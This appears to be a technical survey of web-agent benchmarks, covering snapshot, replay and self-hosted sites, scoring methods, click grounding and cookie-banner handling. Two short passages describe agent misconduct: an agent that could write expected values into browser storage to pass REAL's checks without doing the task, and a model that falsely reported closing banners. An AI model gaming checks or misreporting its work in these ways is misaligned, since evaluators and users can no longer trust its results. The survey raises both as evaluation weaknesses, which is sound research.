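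Three people who had not helped build the benchmark completed 87.1% of the 60 real development tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.0 came close, with 81.7%. Comparing the human score with the 64.8% on the test tasks would be misleading because the test tasks seem harder. All the models in the table did worse on them than on the real development tasks.

WARC-Bench's short tasks seem to reflect wider ability. Srivastava and colleagues compared six models on WARC-Bench and on WebArena, a benchmark of longer tasks. The rankings were the same except that two models, one percentage point apart on WARC-Bench, swapped places. A test of clicking the right point in a picture gave a very different order, with GPT-5 last. However, six models is a small sample, and two of them had received extra training on short tasks.

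The main limitation is that the archive contains only what someone recorded. If an agent opens a menu that needs a file from outside the recording, the replay server returns an error, and the agent can fail the task even if it was exploring sensibly. Srivastava and colleagues also note that many sites that block bots can't be recorded, and that timestamps, random numbers and session codes in web addresses need careful handling. The page also has no working server behind it, so the checks can confirm that an agent filled in a form correctly, but not that a company received the order.

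### Sites that researchers host themselves

A self-hosted site runs its own software, so it can respond to actions that nobody recorded. An agent can search for any product, open the wrong page and go back, or place an order and then cancel it. WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of open-source web applications, such as a shop and a forum. More recent benchmarks differ in how many sites they have, what they can check and how much work they take to build.

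*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of applications among the benchmarks with human-written tasks. Its 300 tasks cover 20 applications, compared with six in WebArena. The applications include file storage, team chat, accounting, photo albums and flight search, and 96 tasks require the agent to use more than one application. Each application follows the general design of a familiar service such as Slack or Airbnb, but doesn't copy all its features or data.

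*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) uses replicas of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Uber. The replicas look and work much like the originals, but their prices, messages and dates never change. The 112 tasks include booking a place to stay and messaging the host about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the models the team tested with its own scaffold, completing 41.1% of the tasks. People given three minutes per task completed 96.4%.

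*TimeWarp* has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. The information and the 231 goals stay the same across designs, so any change in an agent's score must come from the design or from chance. *TimeWarp* found that agents using screenshots were more sensitive to changes in design than agents using text.

#### Checking what the agent changed

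A major advantage of self-hosting is that researchers can check the application's data directly. In WebArena-Pro, a program can query that data to see whether a booking exists, instead of relying on a confirmation message or the agent's own report. Some tasks have no single correct result, so Kerboua and colleagues also use a language model as a judge when simpler checks aren't enough. Some of the judge's uncertainty remains in the scores for these tasks, even though the sites are fixed.

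The replicas in REAL store their data in the browser's localStorage. After a task, a program compares the data with what was there at the start. Storing data in the browser makes hosting easier, but REAL allows some agents to run their own code in the page, so such an agent could write the expected values directly into storage without doing the task. Data on a separate server would be harder to tamper with.

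TimeWarp's shop shows a unique code after each order, and the agent has to report it. A simple text comparison can then show that the agent placed the order.

A benchmark with access to a site's data can still score tasks incorrectly. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. It now checks the stored data for tasks that change something on a site.

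The sites also need a reset between tasks. Kerboua and colleagues point out that WebArena keeps changes from one task to the next, so if an agent deletes a customer's order in task 12, that order may be missing in task 40. The result then depends on the sequence of the tasks. WebArena-Pro avoids this by starting each task in a fresh container, and REAL can restore its original data when the agent's browser opens a special address.

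#### Realism and cost

Yuan and colleagues note that self-hosted sites tend to lack the live web's cookie banners, pop-ups and network delays, so high scores may overstate how well an agent copes with real sites. REAL also removes CAPTCHAs and logs the agent in before the task starts.

Results from Weblica are consistent with this concern. Without extra training, the model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 56.9% of tasks on Kar and colleagues' generated sites but only 28.6% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. The tasks also differ, so tidier pages probably explain only part of the gap.

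Building and storing the sites can be expensive. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 gigabytes. TimeWarp uses a much lighter server and changes only the part of the site that visitors see, which makes it cheaper to add another design. Running the agents adds model fees. One run of all 300 WebArena-Pro tasks cost $166 for OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and $386 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, not including the cost of hosting the sites. Both agents completed 62.3% of the tasks.

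Even on fixed sites, the scaffold makes a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the WebArena-Pro tasks with one scaffold and 48.0% with another, although the scaffolds also had different tools for audio and video. An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* listed 37.0% for the same model, the best result at the time.

AI has made new sites much cheaper to build. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that each site cost $1.93 on average and typically took 20 minutes to build. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a coding agent that starts from screenshots of a real shop, builds a working copy with a database, then looks for bugs and fixes them. In *WebAnything* (2026), related pages share data, so what a web agent saves on one page affects what it sees later. Researchers can restore the original data before each task.

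Kar and colleagues generated about 2,800 sites with Claude Code. Their early sites looked too similar, so they began giving each one a random subject and visual style. The sites store data in the browser instead of a server-side database. They respond in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds per action before. This speed is especially useful for training.

People still have to check generated tasks before using them in a benchmark, because a convincing site can have a broken button that makes a task impossible or a checking program that accepts the wrong answer. Srivastava and colleagues reviewed each generated task and its checking code, and found this faster than writing everything by hand. The $1.93 covers the language model's fees but not this review.

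### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the researcher wants to learn, and a study can combine several.

| Question | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent find the right element on a real page? | Static snapshot | The page can't respond as the original did |
| Can it use a real site's menus, forms and date pickers? | Replay archive | Actions that need unrecorded responses fail |
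| What did the page's scripts do during a visit? | Web Execution Bundle | An agent can't act on the recorded activity |
| Can it complete a purchase or update a record? | Self-hosted application with a reset before each task | Covers few sites, and hosting takes work |
| Can it cope with a redesign? | One replica in several designs | The designs may differ from real redesigns |
| Can it practise on thousands of different sites? | AI-generated sites | Sites may be too tidy, and the tasks need checking |
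| How well does it work on the web today? | Live websites | Nobody can repeat the test exactly |

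## Scoring an agent on a page that cannot respond

WARC-Bench can check the state an agent reaches at the end of a task, but a static snapshot stays the same whatever the agent does. Researchers who use snapshots therefore compare each action with the one a person took on the same page. The comparison is quick and repeatable, but it can mark a good action as wrong, because websites often offer several ways to do the same thing.

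### Four measures

The reference action for each page in Mind2Web is the element the person chose and the operation they performed on it, such as typing "New York". Deng and colleagues score agents with four measures, shown here for one task with T steps.

| Measure | Formula for one task |
|---|---|
| Element accuracy | Steps with an acceptable element ÷ T |
| Operation F1 | Sum of the F1 scores of all steps ÷ T, where F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) |
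| Step success | Steps with an acceptable element and a fully correct operation ÷ T |
| Task success | s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T, where s is 1 for a successful step and 0 for a failed one |

P (precision) is the share of words in the agent's operation that also appear in the reference, and R (recall) is the share of reference words that appear in the agent's operation. Suppose the reference is "type New York" and the agent chooses the right field but answers "type New York City". Three of its four words match, so P is 0.75. All three reference words appear, so R is 1. The F1 score is 0.86, but the step still fails because its text doesn't exactly match the reference.

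Deng and colleagues average the three step-level measures within each task and then across tasks, so a task with three steps counts as much as one with fourteen. A task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the published task success rate is the share of tasks that succeed.

The scoring program can accept an element other than the one the person clicked, because a button often contains a separate piece of text and clicking either has the same effect. It finds the nearest clickable element around the one the person clicked, then accepts that element and any visible elements inside it. Deng and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found the rule sound. However, the rule covers only nested elements. If a product's picture and name on a shop page are separate links to the same product, the program accepts only the link the person used.

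### Every step starts from the reference page

Suppose the task is to find a one-way flight to New York. At step three, the person selected "One way", but the agent clicks "Search". On the live site, the agent would see return flights or an error message, and could correct its mistake. The dataset contains neither page. The evaluator marks step three as wrong and opens the page that the person saw at step four, where "One way" is already selected. The agent also receives a list of previous actions, which shows the person's choice at step three instead of the agent's.

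A mistake affects only the score for that step. Every agent sees the same page at step four, however badly it did on the first three. But the test can't measure whether an agent notices a mistake and recovers from it.

The recorded history may also leave out the agent's own reasoning from earlier steps, which the agent would have in real use. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this problem for phone agents. It proposes putting the agent's own action and reasoning into the history whenever the action exactly matched the reference, and using the recorded history otherwise. The pages come from the recording in both cases.

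### From 52.0% of steps to 5.2% of tasks

The best agent in the 2023 Mind2Web paper used two language models. A small one ranked the elements on the page and kept the top 50. A larger one, Flan-T5-XL, then chose among them by answering a series of multiple-choice questions. Deng and colleagues trained the models on 1,009 tasks and tested them on three other sets of tasks.

| Test set | Tasks | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success | Task success |
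|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on websites from the training data | 252 | 55.1% | 75.7% | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 177 | 42.0% | 65.2% | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| New fields, such as public services | 912 | 42.1% | 66.5% | 39.6% | 2.9% |

If the agent had a 52% chance of success at every step, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing a task of average length, 7.3 steps, would be 0.52^7.3, or about 0.8%. At that rate it would complete about two of the 252 tasks in the first set, but it completed 13. Recovery from mistakes can't explain the difference, because this kind of scoring doesn't allow the agent to recover.

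One explanation is that tasks vary in length, and short ones are much easier to complete without an error. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, sorted 90 Mind2Web tasks by length: 37 had up to four steps, 35 had five to nine, and 18 had ten or more. If the tasks in these groups had exactly 3, 7 and 14 steps, and the agent had a 52% chance of getting each step right, it would complete 14.1%, 1.0% and 0.01% of them, or 6.2% overall. These 90 tasks are a different sample, but the calculation shows that differences in length alone could explain the whole gap.

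Tasks also vary in difficulty. If an agent got 80% of steps right on half of the tasks and 24% on the other half, its average would still be 52%. But with 7.3 steps per task, it would complete about 10% of all tasks, almost all from the easier half. Both effects probably contributed, but the published averages don't show how much each contributed.

For the same reason, the agent with the higher step score may complete fewer tasks. In the first test set, the smaller Flan-T5-L got 50.3% of steps right, slightly less than Flan-T5-XL, but completed 7.1% of the 252 tasks, five more than the larger model. That difference could easily be chance. Step success is steadier because the tasks contain roughly 1,800 steps. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test five times with the choices grouped differently, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for the larger model and 0.2 for the smaller one.

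### The problem of the single recorded route

The main objection to this method runs as follows:

1. Many web tasks have several valid routes. A shopper can filter by price before brand or the other way round, and can find a product through the search box or the menu.
2. A set of snapshots usually records one route per task, with one reference action on each page.
3. The scoring rule accepts only that action, or an element nested with it.
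4. The rule therefore marks some valid actions as wrong, and the score understates what the agent can do.

Deng and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their paper. Benchmark builders choose whether to record one route and score against it, and some now accept several actions. Researchers have to measure how often other routes exist and how much they change the score.

The most direct measurement comes from phone apps. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) looked for every valid action on each screen in 508 recorded tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. Two language models suggested actions, people added and removed some, and three annotators voted on the final list.

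Im and colleagues then tested one agent, built on GPT-4.1, on 105 tasks in several ways. The agent completed 16.2% of the tasks when they accepted only the recorded action, and 34.0% when they accepted all the listed actions. People who watched the agent use the real apps judged that it completed 32.3%. In this test, accepting only the recorded action missed about half of the agent's successes.

Accepting more actions can also inflate a score. If the agent takes a valid but longer route, the evaluator still shows it the next screen of the recorded route, which is usually the shortest route. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent scored 47.9% with all listed actions accepted, but human judges put its success rate in the real apps at 17.4%.

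*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls task success on a single recorded route a lower bound on true success. This seems right in principle, since an agent that repeats every recorded action should finish the task if the live app behaves as it did during the recording. On the same 16 crowded tasks, however, even the single-route score was 29.2%, above the human figure. The difference is about two tasks and may be chance, but the bound isn't guaranteed in practice.

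### SeeAct on saved and live pages

Zheng and colleagues ran an early comparison on the web, testing agents on the same 90 Mind2Web tasks with saved pages and on live websites. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a model that could read screenshots. It first described the next action in words and then had to find the matching element, a step called grounding. In one version, the model chose the element from a list. In the other, a person located the element the model had described, which shows how well the agent would do with perfect grounding.

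In the live tests, a person watched each run, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers updated expired dates, and when a task no longer worked, they replaced it with another from the same test set. On the saved pages, they calculated task success twice, once allowing no errors and once allowing one wrong step.

| Agent | Saved pages, no errors | Saved pages, one error allowed | Live websites |
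|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, choosing from a list | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct with a list completed three tasks on the saved pages and 34 on the live sites. Flan-T5-XL beat both GPT-4 and this version of SeeAct on the saved pages but came last on the live sites. It had been trained on recorded routes from the same dataset, so it may have learned which of several valid actions the annotators tended to choose. That would help it match the reference without making it better at completing tasks.

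Allowing one error did not fix the problem, because a count of mismatches can't separate a valid alternative from a real mistake. The allowance raised Flan-T5-XL far above its live score and left SeeAct far below its own.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the variety of valid routes. This probably explains much of it, but agents on live sites could also correct their mistakes, and human judges replaced the matching rule. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. On live sites, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL differ by only four of the 90 tasks, while SeeAct's lead over both is too large to be chance.

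These are 2024 results, and live scores have risen since. In the Online-Mind2Web entry by Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the tasks using SeeAct's software. But the gap between scores on saved and live pages remains. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with a separate grounding model on a corrected version of Mind2Web's saved pages, and the pair got 47.0% of steps right. If the steps were independent, the pair would complete about 0.4% of tasks with 7.3 steps. On the live Online-Mind2Web, it completed 26.0% of the tasks according to one judge model and 33.3% according to another. The two sets contain different tasks, but differences in length and difficulty are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

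### When a step score predicts live success

Yang and colleagues describe the problem formally. A match with the reference shows that the action was valid. A mismatch is ambiguous, because the action may be wrong or may be a valid one that nobody recorded. They derive a lower limit for the agent's success rate on live tasks:

live success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps and M is the step score on saved pages. η (eta) is the chance that the agent chooses a valid action that nobody recorded. C is 1 if the agent meets each situation as often as it appears in the recordings, and larger if it meets situations that are rare there more often. The limit doesn't apply if the agent reaches pages outside the recordings.

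With seven steps, C equal to 1, M at 0.95 and η at 0.03, the formula guarantees that the agent completes at least 86% of tasks. With M at 0.52 and η at 0, it gives −2.36, so it guarantees no minimum completion rate. This lower limit is useful only when agents make very few errors. The formula also needs η, but a snapshot can be used to measure only M.

A made-up example shows why η matters. Agent A chooses the recorded action in 50% of steps and another valid action in 40%. Agent B chooses the recorded action in 60% of steps and a wrong action in the other 40%. On saved pages, B leads by ten points. On seven-step live tasks with independent steps and no way to repair a mistake, A would complete 48% and B 3%.

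Step scores seem more reliable for comparing versions of one agent than for comparing agents with different designs. Yang and colleagues saved versions of their models at different points in training and compared each version's step score on recorded phone tasks with its success in working apps. The correlation was 0.89 when a training penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour, and 0.63 without the penalty.

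### What step scoring is good for

Defenders of step scoring say it is faster and cheaper than live testing, which requires a working environment and many model calls but yields only one result per task, success or failure. *OpenCUA* (2025) makes this argument for desktop agents and introduces a set of 100 recorded tasks that average 17.6 steps. Annotators listed several valid actions for each step, so an agent is less likely to be marked wrong for taking a different valid route. Agents with higher step scores also tended to complete more live tasks when they were limited to 15 steps.

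Step scoring is also useful for studying one ability at a time. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) used 5,293 steps from successful runs on WebArena. At each step, the agent wrote a short instruction for a human reader and then chose an action. To test whether the instruction affected the choice, the researchers made the agent begin with an instruction they supplied. Its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4% with the correct instruction and fell to 5.5% with one from a different step. The instruction must have caused the difference because the pages and the scoring were identical, whereas on a live site a changed page could have caused part of it.

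This experiment compares the same model under different conditions, and the effects are very large, so it doesn't depend on the recorded action being the only valid one. Small differences between models, however, could come from the scoring rule itself.

### Judging a click by what it does

The same problem affects single clicks. In a grounding test, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and answers with a point. The evaluator counts the point as correct if it falls inside a rectangle around the target. But a click outside the rectangle can also work. Clicking the label beside a checkbox usually ticks the box, and a news site may link to an article from both its headline and its picture.

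*Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The paper calls a click outcome-correct if it has the same result as clicking the target. The target's result is the most common effect of clicking several points inside its rectangle, ignoring points where nothing happens. This definition can give a different score from the rectangle, because a click outside the rectangle may work and a click inside it may do nothing.

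They wrote a program, which they call a probe, to test clicks in Chromium:

1. It moves the pointer to a point, waits 120 milliseconds and records the page.
2. It clicks, then waits between 0.25 and 1.75 seconds for the page to react.
3. It records the page again and classifies the result as a new address, a new window, a request that would change data, a dialog, a visible change to the page, or no effect.
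4. It blocks page changes and requests that would alter the server's data, and reloads the page after any click that had an effect. Every click therefore starts from the same state.

The probe clicked nine points inside each element, one just beyond each edge, and a grid of points across the rest of the page. It made about 1,000 clicks per page on Gitea, a site for sharing code, and 700 on an online shop built with Django Oscar. Yuan and colleagues hosted both sites themselves.

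The rectangle did not match the area where a click had the target's effect for 17.7% of 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar. A target counted as a mismatch if another element had the same effect, if clicks just outside the rectangle worked, or if at least a tenth of the rectangle did nothing. The first cause was the most common, as when a product's picture and title led to the same page.

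Yuan and colleagues then gave three models instructions such as "Click the link" followed by the link's text, and tried out the clicks the models chose. They used 3,586 instructions for Gitea and 1,147 for Oscar.

| Site | Model | Inside the rectangle | Same result as the target | Share of clicks outside the rectangle that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
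| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Oscar | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| Oscar | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| Oscar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

About one in five of the clicks that the usual rule rejected on Gitea were correct, as were about one in three on Oscar. Counting these clicks as correct raised overall accuracy by only about two points because most clicks were already inside the rectangle.

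The effect was concentrated where several elements matched the instruction. On Gitea, 193 instructions matched several elements that all did the same thing. The models scored between 28.5% and 35.2% on these under the rectangle rule, and between 90.7% and 100% when judged by result. Another 301 instructions matched elements that did different things, and scores on these stayed low under both rules, so judging by result does not count every mistake as correct.

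Ambiguous wording in the instructions explains only a small part of the effect. "Click the link" followed by a name that appears twice has two reasonable answers, but Yuan and colleagues also tested instructions that a language model had rewritten as natural requests, such as going to a settings page. The share of rejected clicks that worked fell to 14.3% on Gitea but stayed about the same on Oscar, at 34.8%.

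Most rejected clicks were still mistakes. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on five datasets and found that roughly 74% to 88% of clicks outside the target landed on another element. Some of these errors would be serious, such as clicking "Pay now" instead of "Review details". To judge a click, the evaluator has to know both which element it landed on and what that element does.

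### Why Mind2Web's released pages are not enough

Yuan and colleagues also tried to find equivalent elements in Mind2Web. The saved pages don't respond, so the probe couldn't test clicks on them. The next best method is to look for links to the same address. But the released pages have lost almost all their element attributes, including link addresses, so two links to the same product look like unrelated text.

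The remaining clue was the connection between a label and its field. It revealed an equivalent element in only 1.3% of the 4,838 click steps examined, or about 60 steps. This figure is a minimum because duplicate links, by far the largest group of equivalents on Gitea, cannot be identified in the released Mind2Web pages. Where an equivalent was visible, it raised accuracy on those steps by 12.6 to 20.3 points.

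The original MHTML files and network recordings probably still contain many link addresses, so someone could use them to find duplicate links, but not to tell whether two buttons that run scripts do the same thing. For a new benchmark, it is much easier to test the clicks while the site is still running and save a list of equivalent elements with each page.

### Noise and bias

Random noise makes a score too high on some runs and too low on others, while bias shifts it in the same direction every time. Suppose an agent chooses a valid action in 60% of steps, but the scoring rule rejects some of these actions and gives it 52% on average. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. That average will still be close to 52%, and more runs will reduce its standard deviation further without correcting the 8-point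 error.

Adding tasks of the same kind reduces the noise from a small sample but doesn't remove the bias. Accepting more valid actions and judging actions by their results both reduce the bias, and correcting the reference answers can also help. Yang and colleagues found errors in about 20% of the action types and positions in AndroidControl, a widely used set of recorded phone tasks.

A scoring bias can change the order of two agents if it affects one more than the other. Yuan and colleagues examined this on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 grounding tasks on screenshots. Because a screenshot cannot respond to a click, people judged a sample of the rejected clicks from 11 models. They judged 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web pages to be correct, but only about 1% of those on phone and desktop screens. Across all types of screen, the share was about 20% for the three strongest models and 3%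 for the smaller models. As models improve, valid alternatives may therefore make up more of their apparent errors.

Crediting these clicks would raise the models' scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. For comparison, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of the same size was 1.15 points in 28 recent papers. Retraining the same model with different random numbers changed its score by up to 2.6 points, and none of the papers reported this kind of variation.

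The correction swapped the order of three pairs of models, all less than a point apart under the usual rule. The remaining uncertainty was still too large to show which model in each pair was better.

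## How cookie banners and pop-ups get into saved pages

An overlay, such as a cookie banner, newsletter offer or chat window, appears on top of a page's other content. It usually has nothing to do with the task, but a capture tool saves it with the rest of the page. Agents have often handled overlays badly. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had people give agents 109 tasks on live websites and mark the steps that went wrong. Failing to close pop-up banners was one of three recurring problems.

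### How a consent banner works

European law requires websites to get a visitor's consent before storing cookies that the site doesn't strictly need. Many site owners use a consent management platform, a service that supplies the banner. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, explain that these platforms can also pass the visitor's choice to advertising companies in a standard form. A typical banner works like this:

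1. The browser loads the consent script, usually before the scripts for advertising and counting visitors.
2. The script looks for an earlier choice in a cookie or in the browser's localStorage.
3. If it finds none, and its settings for the visitor's location call for a banner, it adds one to the page.
4. It may also lock scrolling and put a grey layer over the rest of the page.
5. When the visitor clicks a button, the script saves the choice, removes the banner, unlocks the page and starts the scripts that the visitor has allowed.

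This is why a fresh browser profile, which has no stored choice, tends to meet the banner every time.

For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) loaded 2,061 sites from the UK in May 2026 and found a cookie notice on 51% of them. Of these notices, 43.5% were strips along the bottom of the window, 33.7% were boxes in the middle, and most of the rest were in a corner or along the top. Some platforms put the banner in an iframe or shadow DOM, so the crawler had to search both.

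A banner's position only roughly indicates whether a visitor can still use the page, so *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) recorded separately where each banner appeared and whether the page still scrolled while the banner was open.

Other overlays have different triggers:

| Overlay | Usual trigger | Does it block the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | No stored choice | Sometimes |
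| Promotional pop-up | A delay, scrolling, or the pointer leaving the page | Usually, until the visitor closes it |
| Login wall | Content for members, or a limit on free pages | Yes, and it may have no close button |
| Chat window | A delay, or a click on its icon | Rarely, but it covers a corner |
| Native browser dialog | A script shows an alert or asks for permission, for example to use the visitor's location | An alert does, but a permission request often doesn't |

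The browser draws native dialogs itself, outside the DOM, so a saved page doesn't contain them. *WebSP-Eval*, a benchmark of privacy and security settings by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, leaves out tasks that involve these dialogs because its browser-control tool couldn't operate them.

### What can go wrong in the copy

If a cookie banner is open when the page is saved, it usually won't close in the saved copy, because the scripts are gone. The "Accept all" button is still there, but clicking it does nothing. One agent may waste several steps on the button, while another ignores the banner and goes straight to the target.

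The screenshot and the page text can also differ. Some sites include the banner's HTML in every page but keep it hidden until a script displays it. The raw HTML then contains the words "Accept all cookies" even though the screenshot shows no banner, so an agent that reads the text may try to dismiss a banner that isn't displayed. If a capture tool misses the contents of a shadow DOM or an iframe, a banner inside it appears in the screenshot but not in the text.

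An agent that reads only text is at a particular disadvantage in the second case. Anupam and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, the one model in their test that couldn't see screenshots, consistently gave false reports of closing banners it had no way to identify. An evaluator who relied on those reports would have wrongly concluded that the banners were closed.

In a replay archive, the scripts still run, so the banner returns each time a run starts without a stored choice. Its buttons may not work, because some platforms send the visitor's choice to a server, and the archive has no response to return if nobody clicked that button during the recording. A stored choice can also expire, so an archive that showed no banner in June may show one in December. The script described earlier doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the date only for the page's own scripts, and the browser uses its own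 clock to decide when a cookie has expired.

Deleting the banner can leave other changes behind. If the consent script locked scrolling by changing a style on the page's main element, the lock remains after the banner is gone. The page looks normal, but an agent can't scroll to a target further down. A leftover grey layer dims the whole page, so it is easier to notice, but it may still intercept clicks.

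### Why the banner appears only sometimes

A website may show a cookie banner in some places and not in others, so a researcher may save a page without the banner that other visitors see. In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) visited the same 743 popular websites from eight places at the same time. Using Chrome, they found banners on 60% to 61% of the sites when visiting from France, Germany and Ireland, and on far fewer when visiting from Ohio and Mumbai.

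*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) reports the opposite measure, with no banner appearing on 19% of successful page loads in the EU, 48% in California and 43% elsewhere. The two EU figures differ by about 20 points, but the studies used different sites and methods, so neither gives a general rate for the web.

According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), leaving a cookie banner untouched counts as refusing consent in Germany and Spain, but in California it counts as being opted in. Two laboratories in different places may therefore save pages with different advertisements even if neither touches the banner.

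Timing also adds variation. *XBIDetective* (2025), a tool that compares how a page looks in different browsers, sometimes reported a fault because a pop-up had appeared in only one of them. A benchmark builder can check for this by loading each page several times from a fresh profile and counting how often the banner appears. Prasad and colleagues made ten visits for each combination of site, browser, location and consent choice, and ten would be reasonable here too.

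### Five ways to deal with a banner

Researchers can prevent the banner, answer it, remove it or leave it working. Each method changes something else on the page.

| Method | What else it changes | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the consent cookie before loading | Starts or blocks other scripts, depending on the stored choice | Load the page twice and confirm that the site keeps the choice |
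| Click a choice before capture | The same, and the page may rearrange itself after the click | Confirm that the banner has gone, then reload |
| Remove the banner with a filter list or selector | May leave a scroll lock or grey layer, or delete real content | List every deleted element, scroll to the bottom and compare screenshots |
| Block the consent script | Content that waits for consent may never load | Compare the page with one saved after a normal refusal |
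| Keep the banner working | Adds a step to the task | Try every button, then check that the page scrolls and the choice survives a reload |

#### Setting a cookie or clicking a button

To set the consent cookie, the researcher answers the banner once by hand, finds where the site stored the choice, and copies that value into each fresh browser profile. The banner then doesn't appear, but each consent platform stores the choice in its own format, and a site may show the banner again when its list of advertisers changes.

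Clicking is easier to automate across many sites. Prasad and colleagues looked for the buttons of four common platforms, then fell back on a list of words such as "accept" in several languages. This worked on 91% to 95% of the sites with banners. Clarke and Mehrnezhad accepted 899 of 1,058 notices (85%), or 81% without the 38 that needed manual help. Their sample included more obscure sites, where banners are less standardised. At these rates, 1,000 pages with banners would still include about 50 to 190 with open banners after the automatic step.

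Matching buttons against a word list can also select the wrong one. "Accept only necessary cookies" contains the word "accept" but refuses most cookies. An earlier tool made this kind of mistake on 13 of 444 sites, so Clarke and Mehrnezhad skipped buttons that also contained words such as "only" or "without". After each click, they checked that the banner was no longer visible. One successful click may not be enough, because a site can show several cookie banners (*When the Abyss Looks Back*, 2026).

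Accepting or rejecting cookies can also change the saved page. The sites that Clarke and Mehrnezhad tested made an average of 43.4 requests to tracking and advertising services before any choice, 218.5 after the crawler accepted and 44.5 after it rejected. The three averages cover slightly different sets of sites, but 774 of the 899 sites where the crawler accepted made more of these requests afterwards. More advertising can add elements to the DOM and move the rest of the page.

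The effect of accepting cookies depends on the visitor's location. When Prasad and colleagues visited sites from France, accepting cookies raised the average number of advertising and tracking domains that a site contacted from 9.3 to 33.9. From Ohio, the average rose only from 48.5 to 56.2, because many of the trackers had loaded before they accepted.

Rejecting therefore seems better for a stable snapshot, but it isn't always possible. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found a reject button on 718 of the 1,058 sites with a notice and used it successfully on 602. A benchmark that required rejection would lose 43% of those sites unless someone dealt with them by hand. Rejecting may also leave an empty box where a video or map would have been.

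Accepting or rejecting a cookie notice can affect agents that use the accessibility tree. Either choice can remove a page's main landmark, a label that screen readers use to find the central content and that agents might use too. The number of pages without a main landmark rose by 184 among 892 sites after the notice was accepted and by 118 among 597 after it was rejected, or about one page in five in each case. Clarke and Mehrnezhad think the notice itself often contained the page's only main landmark.

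Reloading the page after accepting the banner gives a cleaner result. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) describes a crawler that accepts the banner, clears the browser's cache and reloads the page, so that all scripts that depend on consent run under the new choice. The saved page is then what a returning visitor would see.

#### Removing the banner or blocking its script

A filter list is a set of rules that identify unwanted page elements, often by name. Using one is quick and works on pages already saved, when it is too late to click anything. But the site still has no record of a consent choice, so scripts that need consent didn't start before the capture, and deleting the banner afterwards doesn't add the content they would have loaded.

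Filters also make mistakes. The preset filters in *XBIDetective* missed less common pop-ups, and Bećirović and colleagues mention an automatic banner tool that sometimes mistook unrelated elements for banners. In a benchmark, a false match could delete the target element, making the step impossible for every agent. The builder can catch this by checking that every reference element still exists after filtering.

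Blocking the consent script before the page loads prevents it from applying the scroll lock. In a replay archive, the researcher can do the same by deleting the stored copy of the script. However, other scripts may wait indefinitely for a consent response. The page may then lack its videos, or even its main content, and still look normal in a screenshot.

#### Keeping the banner

A working banner is the most realistic option, but it needs a replay archive or a self-hosted site. The person recording the archive has to click each button in a separate session to capture the site's response. The evaluator should also give agents enough steps to deal with the banner, and should score the final state, because an agent may succeed by either closing the banner or working around it. Some researchers add banners on purpose, as in *RealGUINoise* (2026).

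For static snapshots, clicking a choice in the banner and reloading the page seems the best default, with filters for pages where clicking fails. A person or a vision model should then check the screenshots. Prasad and colleagues used the model Llama 4 to find pages that had failed to load, and it agreed with human labels on 99% of 400 screenshots. A similar check could detect leftover banners, though its accuracy on them would need a separate test.

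### Pop-ups in Mind2Web

Deng and colleagues tried to keep pop-ups out of Mind2Web from the start. They chose only websites their recording tool could access without problems. Before each recording, workers practised the task and closed any pop-ups so they would not reappear during the demonstration. The team also told workers not to close advertisements unless they had to.

When the researchers checked the demonstrations, they also removed clicks that closed pop-ups, because a pop-up might appear for one visitor and not another. Closing one therefore doesn't belong in a general description of how to book a flight.

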